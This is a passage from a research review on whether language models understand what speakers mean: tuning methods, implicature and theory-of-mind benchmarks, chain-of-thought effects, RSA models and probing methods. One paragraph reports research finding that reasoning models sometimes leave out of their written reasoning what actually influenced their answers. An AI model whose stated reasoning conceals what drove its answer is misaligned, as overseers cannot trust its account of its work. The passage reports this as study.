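Many developers then train the model on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate model learns to predict which responses people will rate highly, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model using pairs of better and worse responses. Someone who tells a home assistant "It's cold in here" would probably prefer an offer to turn up the heating over a comment about the temperature. Ratings that reflect such preferences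 connect an utterance to the speaker's intention, which ordinary text often leaves unstated.

Reasoning models get further reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. This training may teach them to compare several interpretations before choosing one, but it doesn't teach them what speakers mean unless the problems involve speakers.

Tuning doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) asked text-davinci-002, a tuned model, "Have you seen my phone?" It replied, "Yes, I have seen your phone."

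### Two descriptions of text-davinci-002

This model was also one of the strongest in the 2023 experiment, and descriptions of its training seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues write that it was tuned to align with human feedback. In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) chose it because it had not been through RLHF. They wanted to know whether exposure to language was enough to produce human-like answers on theory-of-mind tests, and RLHF would have added another source of information.

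Both descriptions are correct. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on responses that people wrote and on model-written responses that human raters gave 7 out of 7. The model had human feedback, because the ratings determined which model-written responses it learned to imitate, but no reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* contrasts this with the next model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

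The confusion was common at the time. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author spent months discussing text-davinci-002's odd behaviour as an effect of RLHF without anyone objecting. A commenter on the post reports asking OpenAI's Jan Leike where the highly rated responses came from, and being told that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its effects by imitation.

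Results from the model therefore don't isolate the effect of language exposure. Jones and colleagues also tested base versions of GPT-3, which are better suited to this. In one of their tests, the Strange Stories, a character says something untrue or non-literal, for example as a white lie or out of sarcasm. The prompt told the models that the remark was not true and asked why the character made it. Research assistants scored the answers without knowing that any came from models. The smallest base model scored 19%, the largest 75%, text-davinci-002 83% and people 86%.

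The 75% score is good evidence that a model can learn to explain many non-literal remarks without human ratings. Tuning may not account for all of the further eight points, because text-davinci-002 belongs to the later GPT-3.5 family and differs from the base model in other ways. Jones and colleagues also caution that language models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. Even a perfect score from a base model would not show that a child could learn the same thing from language alone. A better test would be to train a model on about as many words as a child encounters.

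### Base and tuned models compared

Ruis and colleagues made the best-known early comparison. They took 600 questions with indirect replies, such as "Can you come to my party on Friday?" answered with "I have to work", and wrote two versions of each, one ending with "which means no" and the other with "which means yes". A model got the item right if it gave the correct version a higher probability. They tried six prompt wordings, with and without solved examples.

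| Model | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, base | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B, base | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Cohere 52B, tuned | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5 11B, tuned | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4, tuned | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding.

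Ruis and colleagues attribute the success of the better models to instructions written separately for each training example. Flan-T5's developers instead used one instruction for a whole dataset. OpenAI had not published enough about its models to confirm this explanation, so the most useful comparison is between the two Cohere models. Cohere made one by instruction-tuning the other, and Ruis and colleagues say that this tuning is the only difference. It added less than two points without examples in the prompt but about ten with five examples.

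The solved examples probably helped the tuned model mainly by showing it what kind of answer to give, not by teaching it what implicatures are. Its accuracy did not fall when Ruis and colleagues gave the examples random "yes" and "no" labels. They didn't report this check for the base models, so it is unclear how much of GPT-3's improvement has the same explanation.

Tuning was not enough for small models. In one OpenAI series, all tuned in this way, accuracy without examples rose from 56.5% for the smallest model to 72.3% for the largest. How much a type of tuning helps also depends on the test. Flan-T5 did poorly on this test, but a smaller version of it was among the best models in the 2023 experiment. That experiment used numbered options, and training to follow instructions may help more with choosing a number than with completing a sentence that ends in "which means".

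Tuning seems to help less as models grow. In *PUB*, Sravanthi and colleagues found that instruction and chat tuning considerably improved smaller models, while larger base models did about as well as their chat versions.

Base models have also improved since 2022, so the earlier conclusion about pretraining is out of date. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) repeated the test from Ruis and colleagues without giving the models solved examples. The base version of OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%, higher than the original scores of every tuned model except GPT-4. Even Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has less than a 200th of GPT-3's parameters, scored 63.8%.

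The newer scores may reflect more than learning from ordinary human writing. The questions have been online since 2020, so some models may have seen them. Recent training collections may also include instructions or text written by tuned chatbots, so even a base model could learn indirectly from human ratings. These concerns don't apply in the same way to the GPT-3 models from 2020, the largest of which already did well on the Strange Stories.

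### Explaining why a speaker chose those words

Yu and colleagues also followed 22 models through the stages of training. Each of their 1,300 test items has two replies that mean much the same thing but differ in tone. For example, a colleague asks, "Are you going to the gym?", and the replies are "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" and "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind a reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

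GPT-4.1 graded the explanations out of 10 by comparing them with references that GPT-4o had written and people had approved. Base models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged about 6. Scores generally rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, when they typically reached 8 or more. More pretraining data also helped. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.48, while the much larger OLMo-2-7B, trained on 4 trillion, scored 6.13.

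In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 chose the final version of OLMo-2-7B's explanations over the base version's 89% of the time. But each stage of tuning did not always help. For OLMo-2-32B, GPT-4.1 chose the base model's explanations over the supervised version's 57% of the time.

Some of the improvement probably reflects better writing. Tuning teaches models to write clear explanations like GPT-4o's, and the grader compared their answers with GPT-4o's. The grades agreed fairly well with those from two human annotators, but people may also reward a clear explanation. A base model could understand the joke about Fridays and still explain it badly. The yes-or-no test avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write anything.

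Judging by the base models' performance, pretraining seems to supply much of the pragmatic ability, and tuning seems to add to it and make it easier to use. Current evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement from tuning is new ability and how much is better use of existing ability.

### What happens when models reason in writing

Ruis and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples include written reasoning and the model writes its own before answering. GPT-4 improved from 82.0% to 86.5%, about the human average. Text-davinci-003 gained four points, but the older text-davinci-001 lost seven, and the tuned Cohere model hardly changed.

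In one test item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station, and the reply is "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus. With five ordinary examples, GPT-4 got this wrong in all six wordings. With written reasoning, it got five of the six right. In one answer, it wrote that the speaker "must be implying that there is a bus" that might not be dependable.

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason much like an RSA listener. The model compares the utterance with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else, and infers the intended meaning from the difference. For example, if the speaker had meant that there was no bus, "No" would have been simpler.

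Their method uses the model's own output and no human-labelled examples of pragmatics:

1. The model writes short stories with questions and answers, then judges their quality. For Qwen3-14B, this left 3,000 of 6,000 items.
2. It answers the questions with a script that tells it to compare what the speaker said with the alternatives. The script also tells it to consider "what the speaker likely knows".
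3. The researchers keep the responses that the original model judges correct, and train the model to produce them without the script.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards further answers that the original model judges correct.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B. In the "general reasoning" version, the script's instructions were to use the context to find the intended meaning, but not to compare alternatives or consider what the speaker knew.

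| Test | Before | General reasoning | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories from the 2023 experiment | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Indirect yes-or-no replies | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Substituted names, like "the ham sandwich" for a customer | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full method gained 5.5 points on average, and the general version gained 3.0. The script introduced comparing alternatives and thinking about the speaker's knowledge together, so the remaining 2.5 points could come from either or both. The differences on the stories are small. The percentages fit a set of 169 items, so the full method gained seven correct answers, two more than the general version. Three separate training runs gave similar averages, so the overall gain is less likely to be luck.

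Park and colleagues found that literal errors on the stories fell from 30 to 15, and cases where the model missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22. Errors from reading too much into the text did not decrease. This makes sense, because thinking of something else a speaker could have said doesn't show whether the story supports the resulting interpretation.

This experiment compares kinds of reasoning. It doesn't measure the effect of writing reasoning out, since Qwen3 already did that before the extra training. Nor does it show that explicit reasoning about speakers is necessary, because the original model was already right more than 80% of the time on two of the three tests. But if reasoning about the speaker's choices and knowledge does improve the answers, that is some evidence against the idea that such reasoning adds nothing to what models learn from language statistics.

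### More reliable, but not always right

Comparing the same model with and without written reasoning is a cleaner way to study what the reasoning adds. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports this comparison for Claude. On the Strange Stories, Claude made almost no mistakes either way. On a test with several layers of belief, such as what Ama thought Matthias believed, it scored 100% with written reasoning and 92% without.

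The difference was larger on 14 questions that altered familiar theory-of-mind stories. Claude earned 10 of 14 points with written reasoning and 7 without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without written reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself. They gave partial credit for such corrections, so its first answers alone would have scored below 7.

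de Haan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction fits this interpretation. But the follow-up question also gave it a chance to reason in writing, so the example can't show that it would have found the answer without doing so.

Sometimes written reasoning led Claude away from the intended meaning. In one of the Strange Stories, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father comes in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude considered sarcasm in its written reasoning but decided the father hadn't noticed the mess. Without written reasoning, it got all the sarcasm stories right.

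A model's written reasoning can also follow a familiar pattern too closely. In one of the altered stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. All five model versions tested failed both questions of this type.

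Results from Kim and colleagues, reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, suggest that this may be a wider problem. On one test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its highest effort setting, answered 97% of the false-belief questions correctly, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4o. When the character's belief was true, o1 scored only 49% and GPT-4o scored 80.5%. These are different models, so written reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, o1's high score on false beliefs looks less impressive if it tends to answer as if characters are mistaken.

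### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model that writes "the speaker wants" before it answers has attributed a wish to the speaker, so its correct answers aren't examples of success without explicit mentalizing. Park and colleagues' trained models may be close to human accuracy, but they were trained to reason about speakers, so their scores aren't evidence that such reasoning is unnecessary.

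However, the written reasoning may not produce the answer. De Haan and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes left out of their written reasoning what had influenced their answers, especially when they could have reached the answer without writing anything. GPT-4's improvement on the bus question shows that writing can change an answer, but not which part of the text mattered. The model may have needed the sentence about what the speaker was implying, or it may have benefited from the extra computation of producing more text.

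Researchers could test this by changing "there is a bus" to "there is no bus" in the model's reasoning and letting it continue. If its answer changed too, that would be evidence that it was using the sentence. If it still gave the original answer, it had probably worked out the meaning some other way.

Neither result would show that the model succeeds without theory of mind. If its answer depends on a sentence it writes about the speaker's intention, the model is using explicit mentalizing. If the sentence makes no difference, the model may still have represented the speaker's wishes without writing about them.

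## Tests in which the meaning depends on what the speaker knows or believes

A few researchers have run tests that keep the remark the same and change only what the speaker knows. The results are fairly clear for people and much less clear for language models.

### How people interpret "It's cold in here"

In 2018, Trott and Bergen gave people eight short stories in which "you" talk to someone who ends with an ambiguous remark. In every story you know about an obstacle, such as a broken car heater, but the speaker is present when it is discovered in only half of the stories. The stories never state what the speaker knows, so readers had to infer it from who was there.

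In the first two experiments, readers chose between two paraphrases of the remark. One was a request, and the other was a literal version that mentioned the obstacle, such as a question beginning "Since your car is in the shop". In the third experiment, readers answered only whether the speaker was making a request.

| Experiment | People recruited | Request readings, speaker unaware | Request readings, speaker aware |
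|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (paraphrases) | 42 | 76% | 30% |
| 2 (paraphrases) | 83 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 (yes or no) | 84 | 57% | 42% |

The effect fell from more than 40 percentage points to 15 in the third experiment. Trott and Bergen point out that in the first two experiments, a reader could choose a paraphrase just by remembering who knew what, since only someone who knows about the car would say "Since your car is in the shop". The third experiment also required readers to apply that knowledge to the remark, so its smaller effect is the better estimate of how much a speaker's knowledge changes the interpretation itself.

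These results could still arise if readers heard a request whenever the speaker knew less than they did, whatever the missing information was. Trott and Bergen tested this in a follow-up experiment in which everyone knew about the obstacle, but only some speakers knew of a way around it. Readers heard a request 68% of the time when the speaker knew of the solution and 31% of the time when the speaker did not. They heard requests more often from speakers who knew more, so they were responding to what the speaker knew and not just to a gap in knowledge.

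Readers differed in how much they relied on the speaker's knowledge. In the first experiment, 81% showed an effect in the expected direction, but only 17% interpreted every story according to what the speaker knew, and 19% showed no effect or the opposite one. To find out why, Trott and Bergen also had people in the later experiments read Ernest Hemingway's story "The End of Something" and explain what its characters thought and felt. Those who did this well took more account of the speaker's knowledge, even after controlling for general reading comprehension. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if readers use theory of mind to interpret such remarks.

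In *When Do Comprehenders Mentalize for Pragmatic Inference?*, Trott and Bergen (2020) continued this work with 16 pairs of stories. Some versions state what the speaker knows ("Jonathan doesn't know about the broken heater"), while others only mention that Jonathan was away when it broke. The speaker's knowledge again clearly affected whether people took the remark as a request. Researchers later gave these stories to language models.

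### How people interpret "some"

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested their predictions about scalar implicature on 50 people. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and three letters have arrived today. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at two of them and that some of the letters have checks inside. In other versions, she has looked at one letter or all three.

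People divided $100 among the possible totals (zero, one, two or three checks) to show how confident they were in each, once before hearing from Laura and once after. The phrase "almost always" makes three checks the likely total at the start. If people had already thought three unlikely, a low bet on three would not show that they had inferred "not all" from "some".

When Laura had looked at all three letters and said that "some" had checks inside, people bet much less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, this difference disappeared. In a second experiment, she gave a number instead of saying "some". If she had looked at two letters and said that one had a check inside, people bet more on a total of one check than on three, but no more on one than on two. The RSA model predicts this partial implicature.

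These results leave out many answers, because Goodman and Stuhlmüller's main analysis kept only those in which people bet at least $70 on the expected state of Laura's knowledge. After hearing that she had looked at two of the three letters, people still bet an average of $35 that she knew the exact total, perhaps because she might have found out another way. Judging by the statistics they report, the analysis kept 44 of 50 answers when she had seen all three letters, but only 32 when she had seen one and 29 when she had seen two. When they repeated the analysis with every answer included, using each person's own estimate of what Laura knew, the RSA model's predictions correlated with people's average bets at 0.95, compared with 0.96 in the main analysis.

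### The same tests on text-davinci-002

Jones and colleagues included both designs in EPITOME, their set of six tests. For the indirect requests, they used the 16 pairs of stories, asked whether the speaker was making a request, and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 gave to "Yes" and "No". They counted "Yes" as correct when the speaker didn't know about the obstacle and "No" when the speaker did.

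The model favoured "Yes" every time, so it scored 50%. People scored about 62%. The speaker's awareness strongly affected people's answers (p < .001) but did not reliably affect the model's probabilities (p = .173).

The same model did well on ordinary indirect requests in the 2023 experiment. The two results are compatible because the intended meaning in that earlier set was the indirect one, and there were no matching stories in which the same remark was only a complaint. A model that interprets every hint as a request would do as well on that set as one that takes account of what the speaker knows.

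Comparing overall accuracy is misleading for a similar reason. Jones and colleagues list indirect requests among the tasks on which the model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's, despite the gap between 50% and 62%. Yet the model showed no sign of using the one fact the researchers changed. For this kind of test, how a model's answers change between the two versions of a story matters more than its total score.

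For scalar implicature, Jones and colleagues wrote 40 new stories modelled on the one about Laura. In one story, David orders three pizzas that almost always have cheese in the crust, and he reports on the ones he has checked. The researchers used the model's probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in place of bets. The table gives accuracy on all three tests, including that of the largest base version of GPT-3.

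| Test | GPT-3, base | text-davinci-002 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 47% | 50% | 62% |
| "Some" | 50% | 25% | 56% |
| Number words | 49% | 45% | 72% |

On "some", text-davinci-002's answers were the reverse of what the RSA model predicts. When David had looked at all three pizzas, it gave three a higher probability than two, so it did not draw the implicature "not all". When he had looked at only some of them, it gave two the higher probability, although he had no grounds for implying "not all". The base version scored twice as high, so tuning did not help here.

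### Why these scores are hard to interpret

A general preference for "Yes" could explain the 50% on indirect requests. It would not explain why the speaker's awareness made no reliable difference, because awareness could have lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing any answers. Jones and colleagues checked for such a shift and did not find one, but they acknowledge that with so few stories they could have missed a modest effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the speaker's knowledge completely, and better evidence that it used that knowledge less than people do.

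People scored low partly because the scoring marks each answer right or wrong, while a speaker's knowledge only makes a request more or less likely. A speaker who knows that the heater is broken may still be asking for a blanket. In Trott and Bergen's third experiment, people interpreted the utterance as a request 57% of the time when the speaker was unaware and 42% of the time when the speaker was aware. Under Jones and colleagues' scoring, that would be an accuracy of (57 + 58)/2, or 57.5%, even though many of the "wrong" answers were reasonable.

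The test of "some" has a more serious problem. Jones and colleagues found that people inferred "not all" even when the speaker had looked at only part of the set, whereas Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants did not. The wording may be ambiguous. If David has looked at two of three pizzas and says that "some of the pizzas" have cheese in the crust, he may mean some of the two he looked at. That would imply that one of the two lacks cheese, so "not all" follows even though he hasn't seen the third. With number words, people's answers matched all the effects that Goodman and Stuhlmüller had reported, so the 45% on that test is more informative than the 25% on "some".

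But the model also made mistakes with number words when the speaker's knowledge was not in doubt. When David had looked at all three pizzas and said that one had cheese in the crust, text-davinci-002 rated a total of two as more likely than a total of one. The model drew no implicature from uninformed speakers, as predicted, since none was justified. However, it drew none from informed speakers either, so this result is no evidence that it took the uninformed speakers' ignorance into account.

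The same model could make some use of what characters knew. In EPITOME's false-belief stories, where an object moves while a character may or may not be watching, its predictions of where the character would look were correct 74% of the time, compared with 83% for people. Its probabilities changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. So it may have picked up what speakers knew but failed to use this to work out what they meant, the second of the two steps that Trott and Bergen distinguish. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that information is more likely to get lost when a task requires several steps.

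They also found that larger GPT-3 models did no better than smaller ones on indirect requests, and they suggest that models may need more than the statistics of language to match people. That is possible, but they compared only four base models from 2020, which is little evidence of how a model that can reason in writing would do on the same stories.

### What newer models have been tested on

No published study appears to have repeated either design in its original form on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest to a replication is *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025), which reused some of Trott and Bergen's indirect requests and added suggestions, refusals, threats and irony. In its 200 simulations, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played two characters, each with its own memories and goals.

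One pair of characters is in a room with a window whose handle is broken. One asks, "Can you open the window?" Depending on the version, only the speaker knows about the handle, only the listener does, or both do. In some versions, the listener also learns what the speaker knows. The model chooses the listener's next action from four options. If the speaker doesn't know about the handle, for example, the listener should explain that the window can't be opened.

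GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was low for every kind of remark and showed no clear pattern across the versions. Telling the listener what the speaker knew didn't help. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model was relying on learned statistical patterns rather than reasoning about beliefs.

Their results fit that conclusion, but the model has to choose an action as well as interpret the remark, and different interpretations can lead to the same action. A listener who knows that the handle is broken might sensibly say so whether the speaker is making a request or asking a sincere question. Lombardi and Lenci also give no human scores, so it's hard to tell how many of the model's choices people would have considered wrong. They tested only one model, which they list as a limitation.

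Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5.4, on implicatures that a speaker later takes back. But the speaker's second remark provides the new information, so a model doesn't have to take into account what the speaker knew at the start.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested how written reasoning affects the interpretation of "some" and "or" in 40 open and seven closed models. In one item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model must decide whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. Written reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models more literal on at least one of the two words. For Qwen3-8B, the share of "not all" interpretations fell by 28 percentage points from a starting level below 40%. For GPT-5, it fell by 21 points between the lowest and highest effort settings. Some models, including DeepSeek-V4, became less literal.

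To see when the change happened, Kou and colleagues cut off the models' reasoning at different points and made them answer. Compared with no reasoning, Qwen3-8B chose "not all" much more often after 128 tokens of reasoning, but less often after 1,024. The models typically considered the implicature early and rejected it later.

This is the opposite of what an RSA listener would do if it assumed the speaker had checked on every boy, since considering what else the speaker could have said should then make "not all" more likely. But nothing in "Some boys play" indicates whether the speaker has checked, which is a good reason to withhold the implicature. A model that took this into account would give the same answer as one that had switched to treating "some" as a term in logic, which is how Kou and colleagues describe the change.

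Researchers have to vary what the speaker knows to tell these explanations apart. A model that dropped the "not all" reading because the speaker might be uninformed should return to it when told that the speaker has checked, while a model that reads "some" in its logical sense should not. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios that vary the speaker's knowledge as one of several checks on their main result, and they have released the scenarios for others to use.

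Written reasoning also creates a practical problem for such tests. If a model hardly ever draws the implicature when the speaker is informed, it can't draw it much less often when the speaker is uninformed. Researchers would need to confirm that the model draws the implicature with informed speakers before concluding anything from its responses to uninformed ones.

### Is Paul certain that Julian dances salsa?

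Another kind of test consists of direct questions about the speaker's beliefs. Suppose Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" Paul is asking about John, but he seems to take it for granted that Julian dances salsa. Linguists call this a projection inference, because the assumption remains even though it is part of a question. Paul would seem much less sure if he had asked whether John *thinks* Julian dances salsa.

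Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, compared how well an RSA model, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o predict people's judgements of such questions. The human ratings came from an earlier study by Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser, who had also varied how plausible the assumption was. Readers learn either that Julian is Cuban, which makes salsa dancing more likely, or that Julian is German, and then rate how certain Paul is from 0 to 1. Pan and Bergen asked the GPT models the same questions and requested a number from each.

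The RSA model explains the inference by comparing what Paul asked with what he could have asked. If he only wanted to find out whether Julian dances salsa, "Does Julian dance salsa?" would have been simpler. The model considers five possible questions: this plain one, and versions with "know" or "think" about Julian dancing or not dancing. Longer and negated questions cost the speaker more. The listener then combines this reasoning with their own view of how likely it is that Julian dances:

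P(b | u) ∝ w × S₁(u | b) + (1 − w) × P(b)

Here b is how strongly Paul believes that Julian dances salsa, u is his question, and S₁ is the RSA speaker. P(b) is what the listener would assume about b without hearing the question, and the weight w depends on the verb.

Pan and Bergen measured fit to the human ratings with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). It equals 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is how probable the statistical model makes the ratings, so lower values are better. The RSA model scored 222, GPT-4 309, GPT-4o 342 and GPT-3.5-turbo 380. Adding the RSA model's predictions to those of any GPT model greatly improved the fit, but adding any GPT model's predictions to the RSA model's did not significantly improve it.

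Pan and Bergen conclude that people's inferences about a speaker's beliefs might require explicit belief representations. If this is true, it would count directly against the idea that theory of mind is unnecessary. The difference in fit is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that explicit beliefs are responsible for it.

### Why the RSA model fits better

Pan and Bergen's RSA model has three adjustable parameters fitted to human ratings, whereas the GPT models received only instructions and a question. But the ratings of speakers' beliefs used for the fitting came from a different experiment, with a differently worded question, so the RSA model had not simply learned the answers it was later tested on.

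But the fitting also used people's ratings of how plausible each statement was, such as how likely a German named Julian is to dance salsa. Those ratings came from the same study as the certainty ratings that the models had to predict. The GPT models had to rely on their own estimates of plausibility. They distinguished likely from unlikely statements, but their plausibility ratings varied less from item to item than people's did.

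This may matter a good deal because, for the comparison, Pan and Bergen fitted a regression for each model that predicts human ratings from the model's ratings. The regression can shift and stretch a model's ratings, so a model whose ratings are always too high by the same amount is not penalized. The next table shows the average ratings before this adjustment, calculated from Pan and Bergen's published estimates for a statement of average plausibility.

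| | AIC | "know" | "think" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| RSA model | 222 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 309 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 342 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

GPT-4 matches people's average rating almost exactly for "know" but is too low for "think". The RSA model is too high for both verbs, and its error on "think" is nearly as large as GPT-4's. Averaged over the two verbs, GPT-4 is closer to people's average ratings, missing by about 0.13 compared with 0.18 for the RSA model. The RSA model's advantage therefore comes largely from tracking how people's ratings rise and fall with the plausibility of the statement, which is where the human plausibility ratings would help most.

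To test how much the explicit beliefs help, researchers could predict people's certainty ratings from the verb and the human plausibility ratings alone, with no reasoning about the speaker. If these predictions were as accurate as the RSA model's, the explicit beliefs would be adding nothing, but if they were clearly less accurate, Pan and Bergen's conclusion would be much better supported. This is worth checking because part of the formula above uses only what the listener already assumed and involves no reasoning about why Paul asked.

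Pan and Bergen could also compare the RSA model with the GPT models on only two verbs, "know" and "think", because the RSA model doesn't cover the others in the human study, which tested 20, including "discover", "admit" and "pretend". GPT-4 gave ratings for all 20, and they varied from verb to verb in broadly the same way as people's. To extend an RSA model to the other verbs, someone would first have to work out a meaning and a set of alternatives for each.

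The GPT models' ratings are not very stable either. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul "believes" the statement instead of whether he is "certain" of it, GPT-4's ratings for "think" went from 0.25 below people's ratings to 0.16 above, and GPT-4o's ratings for the same verb no longer differed significantly from people's. The RSA model still had the best overall fit. Pan and Bergen acknowledge that prompting a model for a number may not reveal everything its probabilities would, a concern that Hu and Levy raised about prompting in general.

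Even if the RSA model, which has explicit beliefs, predicted people's responses better than the three GPT models in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show that explicit beliefs are necessary. The GPT models may have learned representations of belief but used them badly, or they may lack something unrelated to beliefs, such as knowledge of who is likely to dance salsa. To test whether explicit beliefs are necessary, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether they have them.

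### Metaphor and other cases where language models do better

Comparisons on other kinds of language have had different results. According to Pan and Bergen, *Large language models behave (almost) as rational speech actors* (Gaia Carenini and colleagues, 2023) found that an RSA listener could closely simulate how GPT2-XL interprets metaphors. GPT2-XL is a base model from 2019, so neither tuning nor written reasoning can explain the resemblance.

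This shows that a system trained only to predict text can reach interpretations much like those of a listener who reasons about speakers. But the similarity is only in behaviour, and the meaning of a metaphor usually depends little on what the speaker knows.

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* reports another favourable result, for the word "strong", whose meaning depends on whom the speaker is comparing. Language models interpreted several complex phrases containing this word much as people do, taking into account how strong people in the context tend to be, but they struggled when the phrase contained a negation. Here too, the context describes the world without describing what the speaker knows about it.

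Language models may fit RSA less well when choosing words than when interpreting them. Pan and Bergen cite a 2024 paper by Mingyue Jian and N. Siddharth, which suggests that language models do not behave like RSA speakers. If so, a language model could resemble an RSA listener without having a good model of how speakers choose their words, which an RSA listener uses to interpret them.

### Letting a language model supply the alternatives

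RSA models need someone to list in advance what the speaker could have said, which is why Pan and Bergen's model handles only five questions. Language models can suggest alternatives for almost any situation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, combine the two approaches in a framework called SAGE. A language model proposes and judges alternatives, while ordinary program code specifies how to combine those judgements.

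Their version for conversational implicatures follows Grice more closely than RSA. Given a story and a remark, it works roughly like this:

1. A language model judges which of Grice's maxims the remark seems to break, such as being relevant or giving enough information.
2. The program picks out the assumption about the speaker that the remark most plausibly violates.
3. A language model suggests four things the speaker might have meant, given that violation.
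4. A language model matches these suggestions to the answer options, and the most frequent match wins.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the step-by-step method on the stories from the 2023 experiment and on new ones that they gave to 285 people. They compared it with asking the same language model for an answer directly. Averaged over three language models, the step-by-step method was more accurate and matched the spread of people's answers more closely. The improvement came from GPT-3.5-turbo and a small Llama model. GPT-4o did about as well without the extra steps.

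Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested two versions without Grice's maxims. One kept only the step that suggests interpretations. The other replaced the maxims with irrelevant statements that merely contained a suitable word, such as "the answer is relevant to building a house". Both versions still led to higher accuracy than the direct question. If the direct question led to 60% accuracy, their estimates would correspond to about 76% with the maxims and 72% with either version without them.

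Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model suggest several interpretations before choosing one. Reasoning about whether the speaker was following Grice's maxims added less. GPT-3.5-turbo was not very good at this reasoning and judged almost every maxim to be broken, which people were more reluctant to do. It was better at suggesting interpretations, which human raters found about as natural as the correct answers the researchers had written.

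GPT-4o's lack of improvement could mean that it was already doing something equivalent to these steps, or that it had another way of reaching the same answers. The stories can't show which, because the steps concern whether a speaker is being relevant or informative, and the stories do not vary what the speaker has seen. For the broken heater story, the program could include a question about what the speaker knows and pass the answer to the step that suggests interpretations. If a model got stories like this one right only with that extra question, this would suggest that it could work out the speaker's knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

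## What happens inside the models

A model might treat "It's cold in here" as a request only when the speaker doesn't know that the heater is broken. Researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether it worked out what the speaker knows or learned what usually follows phrases such as "she was away when it broke". Hu and colleagues were left with the same two possibilities from the answers of the models they tested. To decide between them, researchers have to examine a model's computation, which requires its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The developers of systems such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have not released their models' weights.

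A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons transform the information already there. The numbers the model computes while reading a text are called activations. Nobody assigns them meanings in advance, so researchers need experiments to find out what they correspond to.

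### Probing, localization and ablation

Probing tests whether a researcher can read a piece of information off the activations. The researcher runs many stories through the model, records the activations, and fits a simple classifier that predicts, for example, whether the speaker knows about the heater:

P(speaker knows) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to fit stories with known answers, then tests the probe on new stories. If it does well, the activations contain information that correlates with what the speaker knows. But the probe isn't part of the model, so this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

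Localization looks for units that respond differently to stories about mental states and to matched controls. A unit here is one number in a layer's output. For each unit, the researcher calculates

t = (average on mental-state stories − average on controls) / standard error of the difference

and keeps the units with the largest differences. The method comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists use similar stories to find regions involved in thinking about other minds.

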